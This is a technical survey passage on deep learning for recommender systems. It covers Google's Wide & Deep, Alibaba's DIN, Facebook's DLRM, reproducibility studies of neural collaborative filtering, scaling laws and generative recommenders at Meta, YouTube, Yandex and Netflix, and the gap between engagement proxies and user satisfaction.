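*Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc and colleagues, 2016) described a new ranking model for the Google Play app store, which had more than a billion active users and more than a million apps. The old model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Many of its inputs were combinations that engineers had designed, such as "the user has installed Netflix and the store is about to show Pandora". Such an input lets the model memorize a specific fact well, but it is useless for any pair of apps missing from the training data.

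Embeddings have the opposite weakness. They give some score to every pair, including pairs never seen before, so a model that relies on them can recommend loosely related apps to someone with narrow tastes. Cheng and colleagues joined the two approaches:

$$P(\text{install}) = \sigma\big(w_{\text{wide}}\cdot[x,\phi(x)] + w_{\text{deep}}\cdot a + b\big)$$

Here *x* is the raw inputs, φ(*x*) is the hand-made combinations, *a* is the output of the last hidden layer, and σ converts any number into a probability. The deep part looked up 32 numbers for each category, joined them with the other inputs into a list of about 1,200 numbers, and passed the list through three hidden layers. Because Google trained both parts together, on more than 500 billion examples, the wide part only had to correct the deep part's mistakes, and a small number of hand-made combinations was enough.

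A three-week live test compared the old model, Wide & Deep, and the deep part alone, each on a separate, randomly chosen 1% of users. Compared with the old model, Wide & Deep raised installations from the store's main page by 3.9%, and the deep part alone raised them by 2.9%. All three used the same features, so the gains came from how the models combined them.

The offline results ranked the models differently from the live test. Cheng and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen app that the user installed above a randomly chosen one that the user did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The old model scored 0.726, Wide & Deep 0.728 and the deep part alone 0.722. By that measure Google would have rejected the deep part, but it beat the old model with live users. Cheng and colleagues suggest that one reason is that stored data contains only the apps that users saw,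 while a live system can show new ones and learn from the response.

YouTube later adopted the same design for ranking. According to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019), its model predicted measures of both engagement and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Engineers set the weights on those predictions by hand, so the same type of network could serve different objectives.

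### Alibaba's attention over past behaviour

Compressing a person's whole history into one vector loses information. *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a young mother who has recently looked at a woollen coat, earrings, a tote bag, a leather handbag and a child's coat on Alibaba's shopping site. The company's existing deep model added or averaged the embeddings of all these items, so it produced the same vector for her history whether the ad being considered was for a handbag or a phone, although only part of that history mattered to either.

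The Deep Interest Network calculates a new user vector for each candidate ad. A small network *a* compares the ad's embedding *v* with the embedding *e* of each past item and outputs a weight. The user vector is then the weighted sum:

$$v_U(\text{ad}) = \sum_{j} a(e_j, v_{\text{ad}})\; e_j$$

For a handbag ad, the tote bag and the leather handbag get high weights and the earrings a low one. This is a form of attention, a technique from machine translation in which the weights usually must add up to 1. Zhou and colleagues dropped that rule because it removes information about how strong an interest is. If 90% of a person's history is clothes and 10% is electronics, an ad for a T-shirt should produce a larger total weight than an ad for a phone.

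The model ignores the order of items in a shopper's history. Zhou and colleagues tried adding a network that processed the items in sequence and saw no improvement, which they attributed to shoppers jumping between several interests at once. Generative recommenders later made the order of items central to the model.

Alibaba's test data covered 60 million users and 600 million products. When Zhou and colleagues gave each product its own embedding, the model overfitted after one pass through the data. It kept improving on the training examples, but its predictions for new ones got worse. The standard remedy, a penalty on large parameter values, would have required a calculation over the whole embedding table at every training step, so they applied the penalty only to the embeddings used in the current batch of examples. They also changed the function that each hidden unit applies to the weighted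 sum of its inputs.

With all three changes, the AUC rose from 0.5970 to 0.6083, a gain of 0.0113. Attention alone contributed 0.0059, or about half. In a live test of almost a month in May and June 2017, the new model raised the click-through rate by up to 10.0% and revenue per thousand ads by up to 3.8%. The new model had all three changes and the model it replaced was also deep, so the test did not isolate the effect of attention or involve matrix factorization.

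The advantage of deep models also depended heavily on the dataset. On MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.726, the ordinary deep model 0.730 and the attention model 0.734. On Amazon electronics reviews, the figures were 0.774, 0.862 and 0.882.

### Facebook's DLRM

In *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems*, Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues (2019) published DLRM, a model that extends the factorization machine. They released the model and its code partly to give hardware designers and researchers a realistic benchmark.

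DLRM has an embedding table for each kind of category, such as the user or the product. Each table has one row per possible value, and the model looks up the row it needs. It passes quantities, such as counts, through a first set of layers, which turns them into a single vector of the same length as an embedding. The model then takes the dot product of every pair of these vectors, as a factorization machine does. It joins the products to the vector of quantities and passes the result through a second set of layers, which outputs the probability of a click.

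Several other designs of the time explicitly combined three or more inputs. Naumov and colleagues argued that these combinations may not be worth the extra computation and memory. DLRM's second set of layers can still combine pairs of inputs with one another.

Naumov and colleagues tested accuracy on public ad-click data from Criteo, with 13 quantities and 26 categories, which makes 27 vectors and 351 pairs. The model had about 540 million parameters. Judging by the layer sizes they list, only about half a million of these, or one in a thousand, are in the hidden layers, and nearly all the rest are in the embedding tables. A recommender like this can double in size because the catalogue has doubled, with no change in how it combines its inputs, so its parameter count is a poor guide to how complex a pattern it can represent.

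In Facebook's real models, single tables could take up several gigabytes, too much to copy onto every processor, so the engineers divided the tables among processors. The hidden layers were small but needed more calculation, so each processor kept a full copy of them and worked on different examples.

DLRM was slightly more accurate on the Criteo data than Deep & Cross, another deep model of about the same size. The researchers had not tuned either model extensively and reported no test on live users.

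None of these three companies published a live comparison between a deep network and a well-tuned matrix factorization. Google Play's old model was a logistic regression, and Alibaba's was already a deep network. YouTube did replace a matrix factorization, but gave no figure from a live test. Direct comparisons are found only in academic research, which used far smaller datasets.

### Neural collaborative filtering and the attempts to reproduce it

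In 2017 Xiangnan He and colleagues proposed neural collaborative filtering, which keeps the user and item embeddings of matrix factorization but replaces the dot product with a network that takes the two vectors side by side and learns to turn them into a score. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, including the dot product, so it seemed that the network should do at least as well. The main version, NeuMF, added a weighted dot product to the network's output. The researchers reported that NeuMF beat matrix factorization on a MovieLens dataset of 1 million ratings and on 1.5 million interactions from Pinterest. It became a standard baseline in later papers.

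Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tested such claims in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*. They searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed deep learning for picking a short list of items for each user. When code or data was missing, they asked the authors for it and waited 30 days. They could reproduce only 7 of the 18 papers.

For those 7, they used the original code and the inventors' best settings. They then added simple methods for comparison, including neighbourhood methods like those of GroupLens and Amazon, and tuned each simple method with an automatic search over 35 settings. The simple methods often beat 6 of the 7 neural ones.

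On a small dataset of product reviews from Epinions, the neural method CMN put the hidden item in its top 10 for 50% of users, while a list of the most popular items, the same for everyone, did so for 66%. Another method, SpectralCF, scored far higher than its rivals on MovieLens, but only with the division into training and test data that its developers had supplied. That test set had a much greater share of popular items than a random division would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random division, SpectralCF did worse than all the simple methods and about as badly as the popularity list.

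NeuMF did better than that. On Pinterest its hit rate was 87.2%, just below the 87.4% of an item-to-item method. On MovieLens it reached 71.2%, well above the neighbourhood methods but slightly below the 71.6% of SLIM, a simple linear model from 2011. Its published code also used the test data to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate a model's scores.

The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat every simple competitor by 10% to 20%. It beat SLIM by at most 5%, and on the Netflix data the two were almost tied on the ranking measure the researchers had used to tune them.

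The main cause of this "phantom progress" was weak competition. Researchers often tuned their own method carefully but took the older methods' settings from elsewhere, or compared a new network only with earlier networks. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), covered 26 papers and could reproduce 12. Simple methods beat 8 of these. With factorization and linear models added to the comparison, only 1 of the 12 was clearly better, and only on one dataset.

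Both studies required public data, so they excluded any paper that relied only on a company's private logs. They also left out some tasks, such as predicting the next click from the current visit. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that networks are better at factorization's own task, but they hardly bear on what YouTube or Alibaba had built.

### The dot product against a learned network

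In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020), Rendle, Krichene and colleagues looked for the reason. Rendle, who had invented the factorization machine, was by then at Google. The team used the same data, loss and evaluation as Xiangnan He and colleagues, and changed only the function that combines the user and item embeddings.

In the test, each model ranks the last item a user chose together with 100 random items. The hit rate is the share of users whose chosen item lands in the top 10. With 192 numbers per embedding, tuned matrix factorization scored 72.9% on MovieLens and 89.0% on Pinterest. NeuMF's figures from the earlier reproduction were 70.9% and 87.8%. Matrix factorization also scored higher than NeuMF at nearly every other embedding size, even against He and colleagues' own published figures.

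He and colleagues had tested a form of factorization too, with much worse results. Rendle and colleagues point to a small addition, a learned weight *w* on each term of the dot product:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\Big(\sum_f w_f\, p_f\, q_f\Big)$$

This can disable regularization, the penalty on large values of *p* and *q*. If training halves every *p* and *q* and multiplies every *w* by four, the penalty falls to a quarter but the scores stay the same. Training can repeat this indefinitely, so the penalty no longer constrains the model. In this case the extra parameters probably made the model worse.

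In a second experiment, Rendle and colleagues tested how hard it is for a network to learn a dot product. They generated random user and item vectors, calculated their dot products, added noise scaled to match the Netflix Prize, and trained networks to predict the results. With vectors of 128 numbers and 128,000 simulated users, the networks' error was still more than 0.02 above that of the dot product. For comparison, Netflix Prize contestants took about a year to lower the best error by 0.01. A network with enough units and data can get close to a dot product, but a designer could write the dot product in one line and avoid having to learn it.

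Speed was another argument for the dot product. For vectors of length *d*, a dot product takes about *d* multiplications per item and a network of this kind about *d*². Well-established search methods can also find the items with the highest dot products without scoring every item. Rendle and colleagues knew of no comparable method for a learned network, which makes such a network impractical for retrieval from millions of items in a few milliseconds.

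They did not conclude that deep learning was useless for recommendation. Many of the best networks for language and images compute a vector through many layers and end with a dot product, as does YouTube's retrieval network. They also acknowledged that better tuning or other datasets might improve NeuMF's results.

### Later reproductions

Anelli and Di Noia (2021), in *Reenvisioning the comparison between Neural Collaborative Filtering and Matrix Factorization*, retrained the competing models and got almost the same numbers. These are the hit rates they found:

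| Method | MovieLens | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 45.4% | 27.4% |
| NeuMF | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| SLIM (linear) | 71.6% | 87.0% |
| EASE (linear) | 71.9% | 86.8% |
| Matrix factorization | 73.1% | 89.0% |

Their study also measured variety, which the earlier ones had not, and found that NeuMF recommended a wider range of the catalogue and gave users more varied lists. A platform might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange, though it would need a live test to find out whether users prefer the more varied lists.

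The practices that produced phantom progress have continued. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) examined newer networks that try to infer the purpose behind a user's choices. It found that papers still compared new models with untuned competitors, and that some also limited the competitors' embeddings to a small size. This limit badly hurts matrix factorization, which consists almost entirely of embeddings. The study concluded that progress from even the latest of these models may be quite limited.

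Reproducibility checks have at least become more common. The main conference on recommender systems opened a section for reproducibility papers in 2020, and *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) counts 2 papers in the section's first year and 22 in 2025. Sharing of code and data also improved. But the reproducibility papers largely use the same few datasets and measures as the research they check, so they might not catch a result that holds only on MovieLens.

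### What Netflix found

Netflix engineers tried deep learning on both the classic recommendation task and much richer data. In 2021 Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues reported in *Deep learning for recommender systems* that their first deep models, which used only the record of which users had watched what, brought no significant improvement over well-tuned simple models.

The engineers' explanation matches Rendle and colleagues' results. A recommender starts from the identity of each video, so it doesn't need the many layers that an image-recognition network uses to build up edges, shapes and objects from pixels. It only has to learn good embeddings and combine them, and multiplying them directly is the efficient way to combine them. On this kind of data the best networks were shallow, typically with one to three hidden layers.

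Steck and colleagues also showed that the rival methods are closely related. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short vector and then tries to reconstruct the input from it. Here the input is a list with a 1 for each video the user has played and a 0 for every other video. If the network has one hidden layer and only adds and multiplies, it is a form of matrix factorization in which a user's vector is the average of the vectors of the videos played. If the hidden layer is as wide as the catalogue, the network amounts to an item-to-item table like Amazon's, but with learned entries, as in EASE and SLIM. Mult-VAE, the most successful network in the first reproduction study, is an autoencoder with more complicated layers. These models have so much in common that it is not surprising they perform similarly on the same data.

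Deep networks overtook matrix factorization when engineers added other kinds of information. The networks learned combinations of three or more inputs on their own, and recommendations became considerably more accurate.

Time was the clearest example. Viewing changes with the hour and the season. Children's programmes do better in the afternoon, for example, and horror films do better before Halloween. The usual approach was to discretize time by dividing it into periods, such as days or weeks, and learning an embedding for each. But the model has to make predictions for next week, and it has no data from which to learn that week's embedding. The engineers instead gave a sequential model the exact time of each past viewing and the current time, as plain numbers. This improved offline ranking by more than 30 percentage points over discretized time.

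That figure comes from comparing two ways of representing time in a deep model's input, using one company's stored data. It measures the value of a better input and does not show that a deep model beats factorization by 30 points. The network still mattered, because a linear model can't easily derive features such as "afternoon" or "holiday season" from a raw timestamp. At Netflix, offline gains did not always carry over to live users, though Steck and colleagues report that deep learning also produced large improvements online after they worked on this problem.

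Netflix's engineers found the deep models harder to explain. They also had to retrain the model regularly, because the current time is always later than any time in the training data and nobody knew how far ahead the model could safely extrapolate. Deep models did not perform best on every task. Netflix's homepage uses different algorithms for different rows, and the engineers found that the best method depended on the task and the data.

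Software gave companies another reason to switch. Toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch calculated the training steps automatically, ran on specialized processors and included monitoring tools. Netflix had previously built much of this separately for each model. Its engineers could train neural networks on much more data than they could use for its other models, and they found the toolkits worth using even to train matrix factorization models.

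## What has scale gained, and where does it stop helping?

From 2019 to 2021 Facebook's recommendation models grew about 20-fold in parameters, while their training data grew only 2.4-fold. In *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models*, Ardalani, Wu and colleagues at Meta (2022) tested whether adding parameters still helped. They used a Meta production model that resembled DLRM and predicted whether a user would click on an item. For that design, more data and computation still helped, but more parameters hardly did. Meta later changed the design, and growth began to improve performance again.

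### Meta's 2022 scaling study

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as data, parameters or computation grow. To find one, Ardalani and colleagues trained the model on samples of 5 million to 5 billion examples, passing through the data once. They also enlarged the model in several ways, by adding rows to the embedding tables, lengthening the embeddings and widening the network's layers. The same type of formula fitted the loss on new data each time:

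$$L(x) = \alpha x^{-\beta} + \gamma$$

Here *x* is the amount of data, parameters or computation. The first term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as *x* grows, and β sets how fast. The constant γ is the loss that remains however large *x* gets. Some clicks are accidents, for example, and no amount of data would make them predictable.

For data, β was about 0.1. Ten times the data therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 21%, since 10^−0.1 is about 0.79. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times the data. For computation, β was slightly higher, at 0.12 to 0.15, so halving the loss takes about 100 to 320 times the computation.

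There was also little loss left for more data to remove. Ardalani and colleagues divided all losses by the lowest one they observed, which gave their best model a loss of 1. The floor was about 0.98, so unlimited data would cut that model's loss by about 2%, and ten times the data would cut it by about 0.4%. At Meta's size, though, even small improvements can be worth a lot of money.

For parameters, β was much higher, from 0.4 to 7.6. A high β means the loss falls steeply while the model is small and then flattens. With a β of 1, the first tenfold increase in parameters removes 90% of the reducible loss. Meta's production models were already on the flat part of the curve. For the same amount of computation, a smaller model trained on more data beat a larger one trained on less. Ardalani and colleagues recommended adding data until someone found a better architecture, but warned that limits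 on how long a company can keep data would eventually restrict this.

Guo, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Embedding Collapse When Scaling Up Recommendation Models*, found one reason extra parameters may be wasted, which they call embedding collapse. Each embedding in a table may have 64 numbers, but after training, the embeddings often vary in only a few directions, as if most of the numbers were copies or mixtures of the others.

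When the embeddings in one table span only a few dimensions, the problem can spread to other tables. A table of three device types has three rows, so it spans at most three dimensions however long its embeddings are. When a model multiplies a user's embedding by a device's, each training step moves the user's embedding along the device's, as in the update rule for matrix factorization. This pushes the user's embedding towards the same few directions. To fix this, Guo and colleagues give the model several separate sets of embeddings, each with its own layers for combining them, so that the sets learn different things. With this change, the models they tested improved consistently with size.

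### Actions as tokens

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) changed both the architecture and the input. Like Ardalani's team, they were at Meta, where the existing models used thousands of hand-engineered features. In their example, a good input for predicting whether someone will click on a travel video is that person's past click rate, which reduces hundreds of events to one number.

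A generative recommender takes a user's history as a sequence of individual events, in which items and actions alternate, such as a video, "watched to the end", another video, "skipped". Each entry is a token, the unit that a transformer processes, like a piece of a word in a language model. Slowly changing facts, such as the user's language or the accounts they follow, enter the sequence when they change. A long enough sequence contains the information that features such as click rates summarize, so Zhai and colleagues removed those features.

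Both stages of recommendation then become predictions of what comes next. For retrieval, the model predicts the next item the user will respond to positively. For ranking, the system adds a candidate item to the end of the user's history, and the model predicts the action that will follow. X's current feed also ranks posts with a transformer.

Long histories are expensive because a transformer compares every event with every earlier one, so doubling the history roughly quadruples that part of the work. Zhai and colleagues reduced the cost in several ways:

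- Older models trained on one shown item at a time and processed the user's history again for each. The new model processes the history once and learns from all the actions in it.
- Behaviour is repetitive, so training can skip many events. A history of 4,096 tokens usually shrinks to 776, with little loss of accuracy.
- When the system ranks candidates, it shares the work on the user's history among them.

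They also designed an architecture called HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Unit). Like Alibaba's Deep Interest Network, HSTU does not force the attention weights to add up to 1, so its output can reflect the number of relevant events. On histories of 8,192 tokens, it ran 5 to 15 times faster than an efficient standard transformer. With all these savings, a ranking model that needed 285 times the computation of the old one could handle 1.5 to 3 times as many requests with the same resources.

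In a live ranking test, the new model raised Meta's main engagement measure by 12.4% and its main consumption measure by 4.4%, compared with a system that hundreds of people had improved over several years. The two systems differed in architecture, inputs and amount of computation, so the 12.4% is not the effect of size alone.

Offline tests showed more directly what growth contributed. With little computation, the older models could still win because of their hand-engineered features, but their accuracy levelled off at about 200 billion parameters. The generative models kept improving as computation grew about 1,000-fold. For retrieval, Zhai and colleagues measured how often the correct item was in the model's top 100, and fitted this line, where *C* is the daily training computation:

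$$\text{hit rate} = 0.15 + 0.0195 \ln C$$

Ten times the computation raises the hit rate by about 4.5 percentage points (0.0195 × 2.3). The line can't continue forever, because a hit rate cannot exceed 100%, but it showed no bend in the tested range.

It is less clear how much of this depends on HSTU itself. In *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters*, Khrylchenko, Matveev and colleagues (2026) compared it with an ordinary transformer on data from the music service of Yandex, a Russian company. The transformer did about as well with 126 million parameters as HSTU did with 176 million. In Meta's tests, ordinary transformers had often failed to train stably on ranking. The two companies' training methods differed, but Yandex's result suggests the action sequence matters more than the particular architecture.

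### What "1.5 trillion parameters" counts

Zhai and colleagues describe a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters. As in DLRM, nearly all of them are in embedding tables. For example, a table with 3 billion rows of 512 numbers contains about 1.5 trillion parameters. The system looks up only a small fraction of the rows to serve one user, so its parameter count is not directly comparable to a language model's.

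The encoder, the network that processes the sequence, is far smaller. Khrylchenko and colleagues put the largest HSTU encoder in the 2024 work at 176 million parameters, about 1/8,500 of the total. In a language model, most parameters are in the network, so comparing the two kinds of model by total parameters is misleading. Training computation is a better basis for comparison, and the gap there is much smaller. Over a year, Meta's largest model used nearly as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did, because it processed so many user actions.

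Some newer recommenders have much larger networks. The embedding-based retrieval model that YouTube used for comparison in 2025 had 0.4% of its parameters in its network. PLUM, a newer model that YouTube added to the same system, had 90%.

### Item codes built from content

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does without large embedding tables. In such a table, a video's row number is arbitrary, and the row contains nothing useful until people have watched the video. PLUM instead gives each video a semantic ID, a short code calculated mainly from its content.

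To make the code, one network turns information about the video, such as its text, images and sound, into an embedding. The system then finds the nearest entry in a list called a codebook, subtracts that entry, and finds the entry nearest to the remainder in a second codebook. In a simplified example, a video has the embedding (5.3, 2.1). The nearest entry in the first codebook is number 17, which is (5, 2). This leaves (0.3, 0.1), and the nearest entry in the second codebook is number 4, so the video's code begins 17, 4. Similar videos tend to share the first numbers of their codes.

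YouTube's first codebook has 2,048 entries, and each later codebook has half as many as the one before. Three levels would need only 3,584 tokens to form about a billion codes. Content alone misses some connections between videos, so training also pushes videos that people often watch together towards similar codes.

PLUM recommends a video by generating its code one token at a time, as a language model generates a sentence. Fewer than 5% of the codes it generates belong to no video. The model started as a version of Gemini 1.5, a Google language model, and YouTube trained it further on equal parts watch histories and information about videos. He and colleagues tested what each step contributed by measuring how often the next video a user watched was in the model's top 10:

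| Training before the final stage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| General language model only | 0.23 |
| YouTube data only | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.28 |

General knowledge of language helped, but training on YouTube's own data helped more and made most of the language model's advantage disappear.

PLUM also trained on much less data than the older retrieval model, about 250 million examples a day instead of several billion, and used less than 55% of the computation. It recommended a wider range of videos, too. The set of videos that made up 95% of its recommendations was 2.6 times as large for long videos and 13 times as large for Shorts, YouTube's short videos.

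The Chinese video company Kuaishou has gone further with its OneRec family, in which one model generates recommendations directly, replacing the separate retrieval and ranking stages. *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) presents the OneRec Team's open models, which have 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters and are built on the language model Qwen. On ten public Amazon datasets, the models included the right item in their top 10 an average of 26.8% more often than the best competitors. This is an offline result, and the models had also been trained on other data before Amazon's, so more data may account for part of the gain.

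### Does a larger network keep helping?

At Yandex, Khrylchenko and colleagues varied the size of the encoder and kept the data the same. They used a year of activity by tens of millions of listeners, more than 300 billion events in all, and trained the models to predict the next item in the log and the user's reaction to it. The existing recommender chose many of those items, so learning to predict them partly trains the new model to imitate the old system.

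The researchers then added each model's score as an input to Yandex's existing ranking system. They looked at pairs of songs that a listener had heard close together and liked differently, and measured how often the system ranked them correctly. These are the improvements over the system without the new input:

| Encoder parameters | Improvement in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 1.35% |
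| 18.9 million | 1.82% |
| 126 million | 2.32% |
| 1 billion | 2.66% |

Making the encoder 300 times larger roughly doubled the improvement. All four models used histories of 2,048 events in the final stage of training. When the 126-million-parameter model used histories of 8,192 events instead, its improvement rose from 2.32% to 2.77%, slightly more than the billion-parameter model, about eight times its size, achieved with the shorter histories.

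The model that Yandex tested on live users had 126 million parameters and the longer histories. It increased listening time by 2.26% and the chance that a listener would like a recommended song by 6.37%. Its predecessors had much smaller encoders, shorter histories and a different training method, so this test did not isolate the effect of size either. Cost kept Yandex from testing the billion-parameter model on live users.

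Netflix found that the benefits of a larger network depend on the task. In May 2026, Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, reported on models whose networks ranged from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting the embedding and output layers. They kept the data and everything else fixed. To measure accuracy, they took 1 divided by the position of the correct title in the model's list and averaged the results, so first place counts as 1 and fourth place as 0.25. They fitted a curve with a ceiling, *P*₀, to each type of task:

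$$P(N) = P_0 - \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-a}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, and *N*₀ and *a* set how quickly accuracy approaches the ceiling. The ceiling was 0.311 for predicting long-term taste, and the largest model was already close to it. The ceiling was about 1, the highest possible score, for predicting viewing that depends on the time or on what is available. This curve fitted both types of task, and a third, predicting short-term interests, better than a straight line like the one in Meta's study.

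Netflix then ran the smallest and largest models on a week of real requests from a million users, without showing them the results. The larger model's accuracy was 22.5% higher for long-term taste, 11.3% higher for short-term interests and 7.4% higher for time-driven viewing. Xu and colleagues read the smallest gain as a sign that time-driven viewing has less room to improve, but their fitted curves give it the highest ceiling. Predictions of long-term taste may well have improved the most with growth so far and still have little room left to improve. The fitted ceilings are a better guide than these gains to whether an even larger model would help, although they are extrapolations and assume the same data and training objective.

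Other experiments ran into limits earlier. YouTube tested versions of PLUM that used 110 million, 370 million, 900 million and 3 billion parameters per token. As the computation budget grew, the best size rose to 900 million, but the 3-billion model never outperformed it. He et al. note that the largest model was trained on less than half as much data as the next largest, and in smaller batches because it left less memory free. They conclude that data and model size have to grow together.

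Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation*, blame the data. Logs mostly record items that an earlier system selected, and people click more on whatever is at the top. The team, also at Meta, generated artificial histories by moving at random between related items, then trained language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on these and other synthetic data. The loss fell predictably, and for the histories the scaling exponent was about 0.5, so ten times the data would remove 68% of the reducible loss, compared with 21% in the 2022 study.

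That comparison favours the new method, because these models were predicting artificial histories, which may be more regular than people's real behaviour. Zhang and colleagues have better evidence that the artificial data is useful. An existing small model trained on it recovered more than twice as many relevant items in its top 100 as the same model trained on real logs. Even so, the simplest explanation for YouTube's result is that the 3-billion-parameter model had not trained for long enough.

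Semantic IDs may themselves limit how much scale helps. *Understanding Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs from a Model-scaling View* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested recommenders on three public Amazon datasets, using three-token codes as the semantic IDs. These recommenders stopped improving at about 13 million parameters. Using a much larger language model to produce the codes did not help, and longer codes made the results worse because they were harder to predict. Models that read and wrote item titles as text kept improving up to 14 billion parameters and beat the best code-based model by up to 20%.

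The 13-million figure probably doesn't apply to YouTube, where PLUM had far more data and kept improving up to 900 million parameters. But the text-based models used the same data as the code-based ones, so the codes must have lost some information. *OpenOneRec Technical Report* points out that text has practical drawbacks, because a long history takes up far more tokens as text than as codes, and the model may write a title that doesn't exist.

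### Latency, retraining and stale predictions

A larger model also has to respond in time, and Meta's ad system has milliseconds to choose among thousands of ads. In August 2026 Meta described a design that splits the work between two models. A large transformer processes thousands of a user's past actions ahead of time and stores the result as embeddings. When an ad space becomes available, a smaller model combines these embeddings with the candidate ads and the user's latest activity. Meta reported that prediction error kept falling as computation grew, with no sign of levelling off, as long as the network's depth, its width and the length of the user's history grew together.

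*Massive Memorization with Hundreds of Trillions of Parameters for Sequential Transducer Generative Recommenders* (2026) describes a similar method for histories of up to a million items. One model summarizes the history in a few hundred tokens, and later models use only the summary, so the computation they need stays fixed as the history grows.

Stored results go out of date. Xu and colleagues measured this by simulating a delay between Netflix making each prediction and using it. For short-term interests, accuracy fell by 31% after a day and 41% after two days. For long-term taste, it fell by at most 4%. The billion-parameter model was only 11.3% more accurate than the tiny one on short-term interests, so a day's delay could lose more accuracy than a 500-fold increase in network size had gained.

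Netflix's partial solution was to train the model to predict several titles the user would watch soon, instead of only the next one. This raised accuracy by 22% to 28% when the system used predictions after a two-day delay, but lowered accuracy on two of the three types of task when the system used them immediately.

Recommenders also need computation for regular retraining, because tastes and catalogues change. Netflix trains on 2 trillion tokens per cycle, which is comparable to the training of a major language model. Calculating a score for every title can take much of the computation. Netflix reduced this by scoring only a random 1% of the other titles at each training step and by shortening the vectors it compares. It estimates that these changes cut training computation per token by a factor of 35 for a small transformer and a catalogue of a million items.

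Testing new ideas at full size also takes a lot of compute, and one small test can mislead. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, give an example from Meta. Adding film genres to the input of a language-model recommender made it worse when trained on a small part of the data, but better when trained on all of it. They propose running several small tests and fitting a scaling curve to the results. Halving both the model and the data cuts a run's compute to a quarter, so five runs with both at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full size together use 55% of the compute of one full run. In tests of more than 40 changes to three types of recommender, the curves correctly separated helpful changes from useless or harmful ones.

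### What the reported gains measure

Another live result comes from Huawei's music app. Ye, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *FuXi-α*, tested a transformer that processes the timing and order of events separately from their content. Here are the main live results for the newer recommenders:

| System | Change with live users |
|---|---|
| Meta, HSTU ranking (Zhai and colleagues) | Engagement +12.4%, consumption +4.4% |
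| Huawei Music (Ye and colleagues) | Songs played +4.76%, listening time +5.10% |
| Yandex music (Khrylchenko and colleagues) | Listening time +2.26%, chance of a like +6.37% |
| YouTube long videos (He and colleagues) | Views +0.80%, satisfaction +0.06% |
| YouTube Shorts (He and colleagues) | Views +0.39%, satisfaction +0.39% |
| Ads on Instagram (Meta) | Conversions +6% |
| Ads on Facebook (Meta) | Conversions +3%, clicks +3.5% |

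A conversion is a purchase or another action that the advertiser wants. The rows are not directly comparable. YouTube added PLUM's suggestions to those of its existing system and compared the result with adding the same number from its best older model. Meta's ad figures are cumulative, and the company attributes them to its sequence models together with other improvements. None of these tests compared two models that differed only in size, so the evidence for the effect of size alone comes from offline tests, and offline accuracy does not reliably predict what users will do.

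In Meta's own figures, consumption improved more than engagement offline but less in the live test. Zhai and colleagues measured ranking error as normalized entropy, which is the model's loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average rate. They say that, as a rule of thumb, a fall of 0.001 raises the main metrics by about 0.5%. HSTU lowered the error by 0.0137 for engagement and 0.0197 for consumption, so by that rule, the metrics should have risen by about 7% and 10%. In the live test, they rose by 12.4% and 4.4%.

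Most of the live measures count what people did, such as playing songs, clicking or buying. More listening may mean people found music they love, or that they left the app running. A sale benefits the advertiser and often the buyer, but the conversion count doesn't include regret or returned goods. YouTube's satisfaction measure is the only one in the table that comes closer to measuring users' welfare. For long videos, satisfaction rose by less than a tenth as much as views did, though the two scales may not be comparable.

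Zhai and colleagues hope that models that use long user histories will connect early recommendations to their long-term effects, and so show people less clickbait and fake news. A company would have to record those effects and include them in the objective, but the paper's live tests measured engagement and consumption.

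## Does a more accurate model pursue a wrong goal more effectively?

Most recommenders maximize a proxy for long-term satisfaction, such as clicks or plays. Steck and colleagues at Netflix argue that the gap between the two matters more as models improve. A powerful model can fit the proxy so closely that it departs from the real aim, where a simple model may stay fairly close to that aim. They write that a deep model given the wrong problem "will solve it more accurately than less powerful models would".

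### Netflix's vanishing gains

Netflix's engineers found that some of their deep models predicted past viewing far better than older models did but showed no gain in A/B tests with real subscribers. In rare cases, the deep models did worse. The engineers give no figures for these cases, and a wrong goal is only one of their explanations.

The number of plays is a proxy for satisfaction, and it can track satisfaction over one range but not another. Someone who plays three episodes of a series in an evening is probably enjoying it, while someone who plays the first five minutes of twelve films probably isn't, even though the log contains more plays. The engineers also found that small changes in the definition of the training target could greatly change the recommendations.

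Training data can mislead a model even when the goal is right. A model can predict Netflix's logs well by learning which titles an earlier system made prominent, but this helps little once the new model determines what is prominent. One standard correction gives extra weight to training examples from situations that the log underrepresents, but it works less well with powerful networks.

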